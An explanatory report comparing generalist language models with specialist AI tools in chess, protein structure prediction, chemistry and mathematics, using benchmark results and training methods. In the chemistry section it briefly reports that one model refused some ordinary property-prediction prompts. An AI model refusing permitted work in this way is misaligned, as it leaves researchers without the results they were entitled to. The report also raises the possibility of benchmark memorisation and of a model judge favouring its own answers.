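# Generalist language models and narrow superhuman AI tools: what joining them would mean for scientific discovery

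## What separates a generalist language model from a narrow superhuman system?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. People use them for almost any task that can be expressed in words, including translation, programming, legal drafting and answering questions about chemistry. Other AI systems do one job. Stockfish plays chess, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins but cannot discuss its predictions.

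A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a generalist because a single trained network can do many kinds of task without retraining. Stockfish and AlphaFold are specialist tools, and they are also narrow superhuman systems because no human matches them at their one task. Someone using AlphaFold still has to decide which protein is worth a prediction, read the literature on it, run the program and work out what the result implies for the next experiment. The interest in joining the two kinds of system comes from the possibility that a generalist model might do a good part of that work.

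### Depth and breadth

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI…*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid for describing this difference. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term that roughly means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance.

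| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
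| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, however well it does on a few. That rule put the chatbots of 2023 at the bottom, because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy.

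The chatbots' placement in the table is out of date, because their developers have since replaced those models several times with far stronger ones, particularly at mathematics. The placement was also less certain than Stockfish's, which anyone can check by playing against the program. Morris and colleagues offered no test for generality, called their placements approximate, and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass.

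### How Stockfish and AlphaZero play chess

Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016. At that time it scored a position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It chose moves with alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through moves and replies, assumes each side picks its best option, and skips any branch that is provably worse than another. Its skill came from decades of human work and from searching about 70 million positions a second. In a 2020 post, its developers introduced NNUE, an evaluation method that uses a small neural network. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of language models' understanding of chess, cites that post.

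AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, began with no human chess knowledge beyond the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a cycle that runs like this:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability **p** for each possible move, and a number *v*, its estimate of the final result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are noise.
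2. Before each move the program runs a tree search of 800 simulated continuations. At every step a simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of visits each move collects becomes a second set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead.
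3. The program plays both sides of the game this way until the end, when the rules supply the actual result *z*.
4. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce a single quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term, scaled by a constant *c*, keeps the parameters from growing too large. Step 1 then repeats with the improved network, which makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target to learn from.

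AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It surpassed Stockfish after about four hours. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish 8 with a minute per move, winning 28 and drawing 72 while examining only about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish has changed substantially since then, so the score doesn't show which program is stronger today. The match did show that a program given no handmade chess knowledge could beat one built on the best available.

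Whatever generality AlphaZero had lay in its training method and in the engineers who applied it. The method carried over from chess to shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost no changes, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Part of the limit is built into the network's design. The chess network's move output is a list of probabilities over 4,672 possible moves, and it cannot express anything else.

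### How AlphaFold learned

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely governs what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but finding its shape by experiment takes months to years. Experimenters had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions with known sequences, when Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) published the second version of AlphaFold in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of effort had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

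AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured. It couldn't learn through self-play, because there are no game-like rules for checking whether a predicted shape is right. Physics could provide a check in principle, but simulating the forces is intractable for even moderately large proteins. The network trained mainly on structures released up to 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For each protein, it received the sequence and related sequences from other organisms, which help because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close in space. The network then predicted coordinates for the atoms, and training penalised their distance from the measured ones.

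The team also ran a trained network on roughly 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions it rated most reliable, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture in which 75% of the examples came from those predictions. This looks a little like self-play, but it still depends on laboratory work because the first network learned from measured structures. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, a cell biologist's tribute to AlphaFold, also notes the system's debt to decades of experiments. Accuracy fell substantially when the system had little evidence to draw on, as with proteins that had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

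The test was the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured shapes. Nobody can train on the answers, so CASP provides much better evidence than a score on structures that were already public.

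In the 2020 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 round, credits AlphaFold 2 with having largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains. Other problems in the field remain open, and CASP reports signs of a plateau in some key areas in 2024.

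### How a language model learns

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage of text, adjusting its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and increasingly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result.

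Generalist language models and narrow superhuman systems differ mainly in what corrects their errors during training. AlphaZero learns from whether it wins or loses, regardless of what grandmasters think of its moves. AlphaFold's training compares its predictions with measured protein structures. In the first stage of a language model's training, the correct answer is whatever somebody wrote next, so if a thousand people have written the same mistake, the model learns to predict the mistake. This stage gives the model a working knowledge of nearly every subject people write about, but no particular pressure to outperform the best experts in any one of them. Later stages add that pressure where results can be checked, and to that extent make the training more like AlphaZero's.

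### Superhuman compared with whom?

"Superhuman" is easy to understand in chess, where people play the machine and lose. It is less clear for protein structure prediction, because nobody can look at a string of several hundred amino acids and say where the atoms go. Morris and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts structures "above the level of the world's top scientists", and they count any ability that humans lack as superhuman by definition. AlphaFold does outperform an unaided scientist, but a pocket calculator would also count as superhuman under much the same test.

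CASP allows a fairer comparison because it has long accepted "human" entries from expert teams with their own software. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that these teams get two weeks for most targets and may look at what the automatic servers submitted, while the servers get 72 hours and see nobody else's work. In the round that Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the human teams were still ahead, though the servers were catching up. By 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of both. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review that compared several methods on the 2020 targets, gives it an average score of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.74 for the best human team listed and 0.70 for the best server. For scientific work, "superhuman" should mean outperforming experts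 who have good tools and plenty of time, as AlphaFold 2 did.

AlphaFold's accuracy was competitive with laboratory experiments in a majority of cases, and it needed minutes to hours of computing. It could not have scored better than experiment, because its predictions were judged against experimental structures. Its advantages over the laboratory are speed and cost, and a scientist who needs to be certain of one protein's structure still has reason to determine it experimentally.

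### Three ways to join them

A tool call is a structured request in which a generalist model names a program and its inputs. Other software runs the program and returns the output to the model. An agent is a generalist model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, observing the result and continuing towards a goal. (Morris and colleagues reserve "agent" for a fully autonomous AI, which is a much stronger requirement.) A scorer is a procedure that automatically grades a candidate solution, such as a test suite for code, a simulator or a proof checker.

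Only some problems come with a reliable way to score an answer. The rules of chess determine the result of a finished game instantly and without error, but no comparable check exists for a protein whose structure nobody has measured. AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, and Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between that estimate and the true accuracy across 10,795 protein chains. The estimate is useful, but an agent that treated it as a grade would sometimes be confident in a wrong structure.

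A generalist model could come to play superb chess in three ways. The simplest is to call an existing tool, sending the position to Stockfish and passing on the move it returns. The model could also build a tool, by writing an engine or by setting up and running the training of a network like AlphaZero's. Or it could acquire the skill itself, through training that changes its own parameters until it plays well without outside help. All three might produce the same move, but they differ in how easily people can evaluate and reuse what produced it. Stockfish and AlphaFold had public track records before any language model called them, whereas a tool the model has just built has no record until someone tests it. A skill inside the model's own parameters is not a separate program that people can take out, examine and use elsewhere.

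### Two loops that share a name

People who write about AI and research often use the phrase "closing the loop", which has two meanings. One refers to the experimental loop, in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment, the experiment to a result, and the result to a revised hypothesis. This loop is closed when AI carries out every step, including choosing what to try next and operating the equipment. A laboratory could close this loop for battery materials, for example, and produce better batteries without changing the AI.

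The other is the AI development loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The loop is closed when it runs without human researchers. If each generation also speeds up development of the next, the result is recursive improvement, which is the basis for the more dramatic forecasts.

The experimental loop and the development loop are easy to confuse because AI research is an experimental science. An agent that proposes a change to a training method, runs it and reads the results has closed an experimental loop whose subject is AI. The development loop stays open as long as people decide which of those results go into the next model. AlphaZero's self-play is similarly easy to mistake for AI improving AI. Its network improved over 44 million games with no human involved, but its learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, and any change to that algorithm would have had to come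 from the people at DeepMind.

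## How do generalist models compare with specialist tools today?

Specialist tools are still far ahead of generalist models in chess, but a generalist did better on five of six chemistry tasks in an October 2026 comparison. The common description of chatbots as knowing a little about everything and being expert at nothing was fair in 2023, but it needs testing on recent models by giving them the same tasks as specialist tools.

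### Chess ratings on one scale

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how many points player A will score per game against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent expects about 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects about 0.91.

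The newest chess ratings for language models come from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) at Princeton University. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, they had each model play 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. Several of the engines were copies of Stockfish that could examine only a fixed number of positions before each move. They converted the engines' ratings to the scale of Lichess, a free chess site, so that the models' ratings could be compared with those of people who play there.

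| Player | Rating (Lichess scale) |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Median FIDE master (a lower title) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

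Gemini 3.1 Pro rated slightly above the chess engine Stockfish when Stockfish was limited to examining 100 positions per move, and far below it when the limit was 1,000. At 3,000 positions, Stockfish is stronger than the median grandmaster, and Gemini would score about 2.5 points in 100 games against it, according to the rating formula. Stockfish examines 3,000 positions in a small fraction of a second, and the version people normally use has no such limit.

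The comparison with people probably overstates the models' strength. The human ratings come from blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, while the models reasoned at their "high" setting. Games were expensive, often more than $15 each with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers played few of them. By the usual error formula for Elo estimates, Gemini's rating after 32 games against these opponents is uncertain by roughly 170 points in either direction. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be luck, but its deficit against Stockfish is too large for luck to explain.

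Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in September 2026. These models may well play better, but they would have to be more than 600 points stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro just to match the 3,000-position Stockfish.

### Why ratings from different pools don't mix

Stockfish's usual rating looks much higher than any in that table. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine in the style of AlphaZero, at 3444 as of 19 April 2026. Both ratings come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rank engines by their games against other engines. The 1,451-point difference between Stockfish's 3652 and Gemini's 2201 is not a meaningful measure of the gap between them.

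The formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a pool would leave the predicted results unchanged, so each pool's starting point has to be set by convention. Two pools can be connected only through players whose strength is known in both, and the Leela networks provided that link for the Princeton ratings.

Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which language models play one another, is the clearest example of a rating scale with an arbitrary starting point. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 40 games between each pair of leading models as of February 2026, with each model playing white in 20. The scale starts at zero for the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 1297, OpenAI's o3 on 1009 and GPT-5.2 on 933, while Claude Opus 4.5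 scored 236. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1325 is only its lead over DeepSeek V3.2, so it isn't comparable to a human rating of 1325, which would indicate a modest club player.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has at least three chess ratings. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports 2201 in the Princeton games and 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard. The third, 1149 on a leaderboard called ChessBench, deserves less weight because it comes second-hand from *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of that leaderboard credited to the chatbot Claude. Still, the ratings span more than 1,000 points for models of the same name. On a single scale, a gap that large would mean the weaker player scoring about one point in 400 games.

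These tests differ in their rules and settings as well as their rating scales. Game Arena's models received the current position and the full list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let models request the board and the legal moves but withheld the history of the game. Its best result against an engine was 758, for o3 at its low reasoning setting, on a scale that approximates Chess.com ratings. The 1,443-point difference between 758 in 2025 and 2201 in 2026 therefore does not measure how much language models improved.

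Language models have clearly improved at chess, though. Kolasani and colleagues first had 44 models play 30 chess games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without special training for reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games, while reasoning models won 45.4%. Only o3 at its medium setting won every game. A model that can compete with even a weakened Stockfish is much stronger than most of these.

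### Puzzles and illegal moves

Puzzles avoid the rating problem because everyone gets the same positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether a model can name the only good move in each of 100 positions that don't appear in any published game. To create them, a program plays six random moves for each side, and Stockfish finishes the game at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for a position where the player missed the only good move, and the program discards positions where that move is an obvious capture.

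When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, since AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on it. The 2025 model scores are now old, and they understated some models because an audit found that several versions of Claude often used up their text allowance before submitting an answer. Epoch AI changed the procedure and reran the models it could in October 2026.

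Bhaskar and colleagues used an easier standard on 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. A move counted as a mistake only if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move met this standard in 82.5% of the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 81.9%. When the models had to give the whole sequence of moves without a mistake, the figures fell to 66.9% and 65.1%. In tactical puzzles the first move often gives up a piece for a gain several moves later, so a model that finds the first move but gets the rest wrong may not have understood why it works. Stockfish would score perfectly on either test, because its own analysis was used to judge the moves.

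Language models also propose illegal moves, which Stockfish never does. The rate depends heavily on the test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports illegal moves in 74.7% of positions for GPT-3.5, 41.47% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. Part of that test used positions unlike anything in the models' training data, and the models did worst on these.

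Illegal moves are rare in complete chess games between stronger models. Game Arena allowed three retries after an illegal or badly formatted move, and a fourth failure lost the game. The two Gemini 3 models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average and GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings. Leaving the king in check was a frequent error.

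ChessBench's measure multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without any illegal move. The reported figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. According to the analysis, models break the rules because they lose track of the board. It cites a test in which giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal play from 8% to 73%. That explanation may be right, but with the list, the model only had to copy out one entry, and it still failed 27% of the time. Those failures can't come from losing track of the board and might instead reflect trouble following instructions.

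### A language model with a chess engine inside

The strongest chess-playing language model in the Princeton experiments was QUEEN, a small model that Bhaskar and colleagues built themselves. It joins a 3-billion-parameter language model to a Leela network with 240 million parameters. As the language model writes, extra layers feed it the numbers Leela computes while choosing a move, but not the move itself. The language model has to learn to interpret those numbers.

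Training began with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. The team then ran a loop similar in spirit to AlphaZero's:

1. The model explains a position and suggests three moves.
2. It explains each of the three positions that would follow.
3. A second language model merges those three explanations into a better explanation of the original position.
4. The team discards the result if Stockfish judges its line of play worse than the one the model first gave, and trains the model on what is left.

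Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster and almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leela was essential. Before those rounds, a version of QUEEN without it scored 514 instead of 1782.

QUEEN was still weaker than the Leela network inside it, so some of the network's skill was lost in the translation to language. Its explanations were also worse than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for its own explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favored its own work, but it also scored Gemini above QUEEN, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. An engine is the better choice for finding the best move, though a general model may explain that move better.

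### Predicting the properties of molecules

*General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026) compared three general models with eleven chemical ones, including ChemBERTa-2 and MoLFormer. Developers train most chemical models on huge numbers of molecular structures, often by hiding part of a molecule and having the network fill it in. A chemist can then adapt the model to predict a particular property from a small set of measurements. These models are not superhuman in the way Stockfish and AlphaFold are. No contest like CASP has shown them beating expert chemists who have good software.

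The team drew 100 molecules at random from each of five datasets, one of which supplied two of the six tasks. In each run, they set aside 40 molecules for testing and gave the models the other 60 with their values. The chemical models used 50 of those for training and 10 for choosing between settings. The general models received all 60 in a prompt, with each molecule's structure encoded as a text string next to its value. They had to predict the values of the other 40 without writing or running code. The team repeated this with 15 different splits of the same 100 molecules.

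For five of the tasks the answer is a number, and the score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The sixth task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits BACE1, an enzyme that drug developers have targeted against Alzheimer's disease. The score for this task is the probability that a model ranks a random inhibitor above a random non-inhibitor, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

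| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Energy change on dissolving in water (FreeSolv) | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for fat over water (lipophilicity) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| BACE1 inhibition | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Astra's lead is real, but the table exaggerates it on some tasks. The chemical model's score of −4.66 for solubility means that its squared errors were more than five times as large as those from guessing the average. The team picked each chemical model by its score on just 10 molecules per split, and here that produced predictions no chemist would have used. A much simpler method, which feeds 43 standard molecular descriptors into a model pretrained on tables of data, scored 0.64 on the same task. It also beat the best chemical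 model on FreeSolv, with 0.86, and on orbital energy, with 0.70. Astra still beats this method on all three tasks, by 0.28, 0.11 and 0.15 respectively.

The 0.99 for total energy is also less impressive than it looks, because a molecule's total energy depends mostly on which atoms it contains, and the text string shows them.

### Did the models already know the answers?

All five datasets are public, and some have been in use for more than a decade, so a general model may have been trained on the values it is supposed to predict. Ostarkov and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they kept the same 60 molecules and values but shuffled which value went with which molecule. A model that learns only from the prompt should score very poorly on this version, because the examples are mismatched. A good score means that the model is getting its answers from somewhere other than the prompt.

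Claude Opus 5.5 did well on several of the shuffled tests. It had beaten Astra on solubility and FreeSolv in the normal version, so the team marked those successes as possible memorisation. It also refused some prompts on solubility, lipophilicity and BACE1. Gemini 4 Argon's scores followed a similar pattern to Astra's but were usually slightly lower.

The team acknowledges that the control can't settle the question. A chemist who saw oily molecules listed as highly soluble would assume there was a mistake and answer from general knowledge. A capable model could do the same without remembering any particular value. The control can also miss memorisation, because a model might recognise a dataset from correct values and recall the rest, but follow the prompt when the values look unfamiliar. Finding out requires testing models on unpublished measurements, as CASP does with protein structures.

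One result suggests that models like Astra do more than store facts about molecules. The team also tested Gemini Embedding 2, a general model that turns a molecule's text into a list of numbers without reasoning. Its predictions were poor and sometimes close to random. Ostarkov and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning matters, though the embedding model and Astra differ in many other ways.

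### How much data the specialists need

The chemical models catch up when they get more measurements. Ostarkov and colleagues tested this on orbital energy alone, with new samples from the same dataset:

| Molecules with known values | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 100 | not tested | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 0.97 |

The headline claim that chemical models need ten times as much data to match Astra is a fair rough summary of a coarse experiment. A chemical model with 1,000 molecules did slightly better than Astra with 60. That is about 17 times the data, but the chemical model could have caught up anywhere between 100 and 1,000 molecules. A chemical model with 10,000 molecules also beat Astra with 1,000.

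The first row matters most for many chemists because, according to Ostarkov and colleagues, most research decisions in chemistry rest on fewer than 100 measurements, which can take years to collect. A laboratory with 10,000 measurements has good reason to train a specialist model, which can also screen molecules in bulk. A general model, by contrast, has to reason about every molecule in the prompt and eventually reaches its output limit.

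### Proteins and biological molecules

BACE1 was the one task about a protein, and the specialist model did clearly better on it. ChemBERTa-2, a 2022 model used here with a 2026 prediction method, ranked an inhibitor above a non-inhibitor 85% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ChemBERTa-2 led in all 15 splits. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest that chemical models do well here because their training data consists largely of biologically relevant molecules. Researchers already use these models in biology, for instance to choose which compounds to test against the bacterium that causes pneumococcal disease.

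This result covers only 100 molecules from one dataset, so it is weak evidence about biology as a whole. Astra's success with small molecules also gives no reason to think it could do what AlphaFold does, because deciding whether a molecule blocks an enzyme is a yes-or-no judgement, while AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom in a protein.

### Are chatbots still expert at nothing?

Generalist language models are no longer below expert level in mathematics, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. They are also no longer below expert level at predicting molecular properties from a few dozen measurements, at least compared with the specialist models chemists have been using. They still fall short in chess if "expert" means competitive with engines or titled players, although Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat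 most casual players.

A model's skill at one task is also a poor guide to its skill at another. Game Arena included two-player poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair of models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best at chess, lost an average of 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. GPT-5.2, fourth at chess, won an average of 47 and came out ahead against every opponent. The models played only other language models, so we can't tell from these results how GPT-5.2 would do against the specialist poker programs that beat professionals years ago.

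## Why did specialist tools lead, and will general models absorb their skills?

Specialist tools led because their developers gave them the right data, a training target that matched the task, almost unlimited practice, a built-in search procedure, and networks that needed little enough compute to run millions of times. In mathematics, developers have given general models much of the same, and those models have overtaken the specialist systems of 2024. Protein structure prediction will be harder for general models to absorb, and absorbing specialist chess skill may never be worth the effort.

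### What the specialists had

AlphaFold learned from the measured positions of atoms. There is plenty of text about proteins, but a sentence about an enzyme's shape carries far less information than a list of where its thousands of atoms sit. Similarly, the internet is full of recorded chess games, but they show only the move played at each turn and leave out how good the other thirty or so legal moves were.

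The training target also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the data. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained small chess networks in three ways. A network trained to predict the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for one trained to predict the value of whole positions and 65.7% for one trained to copy Stockfish's chosen move. Copying moves is closest to what a language model does with a game record. Ruoss and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the amount of training data, because each position supplies only one chosen move but about thirty move values. A further test with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

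AlphaZero could also practise for as long as its developers liked, because scoring a finished game takes almost no computation. The first stage of a language model's training, by contrast, involves no practice.

Search adds a lot to a trained network's strength. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's evaluation network rated 1992 without search and 2470 with a search of 400 simulated continuations. The same amount of search raised Leela Chess Zero from 2418 to 2858. A language model can also write out possible continuations, but each word takes another run of a very large network.

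Practice and search are affordable only because specialist networks are small. The AlphaZero network in that tournament had 27.6 million parameters. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost $15 or more in the Princeton tests. At that price, AlphaZero's 44 million training games would have cost at least $660 million.

### A chess program that doesn't look ahead

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

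The largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes in a position *s* and a possible move *a*. It divides the range from a 0% to a 100% chance of winning into 128 bands and outputs a probability *p* for each band. The move's estimated value is the average over the bands:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{128} p_k(s,a)\, z_k$$

Here *z* is the chance of winning that each band represents. The program calculates this value for every legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without working through the opponent's replies.

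The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 66.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from OpenAI. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the score. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) had found that a small change in training, giving partial credit for a guess in a neighbouring band, helped the largest network catch up with AlphaZero's search on these puzzles.

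The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help from Stockfish in winning positions, where it tended to make no progress because several moves looked equally certain to win. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the team checked this with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among them.

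A transformer can play very good chess with the right data and training, so the architecture isn't what holds general language models back. But the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained depended on a specialist for every label, and it still rated about 400 points below Stockfish running at 50 milliseconds per legal move. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), built transformers with features specific to chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these play better than their own at a similar size, with less computation.

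### From AlphaProof to general models

Mathematics is the clearest case of general models taking over work once done by specialist systems. In 2024 the best AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, came from specialist systems at Google DeepMind. Liu (2026) recounts their history in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. AlphaGeometry, which joined a language model to a program that deduces geometric facts, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In July 2024 its successor and AlphaProof together reached silver-medal level. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Liu points out that such systems searched a narrow space that their designers fixed in advance, and that software checked every candidate.

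A year later, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. The olympiad certified DeepMind's result, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's proofs. Both general models scored higher than the specialist tools had, but their proofs lacked the certainty of a check in Lean.

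Olympiad problems suit a machine better than research does. Liu compares them to chess, because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive to train on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a harder test of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. Each answer is a single exact number, so graders don't have to read a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a FrontierMath problem writer, reports that these numbers typically have 20 digits or more, which makes them too long to guess.

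GPT-5 Pro once held the FrontierMath Tier 4 record with 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from more than one version of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Faulty problems can hold scores down, but changes to 19 of the 50 problems can't account for a rise this large.

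OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, which raises the concern that its models have trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. If the model had trained on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4, but the samples are small, the difference was not statistically significant, and later models could still train on the answers.

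A correct numerical answer also doesn't guarantee a good argument. Epoch AI reports in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, judged the AI solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another problem writer thought models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

### Problems nobody had solved

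Because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

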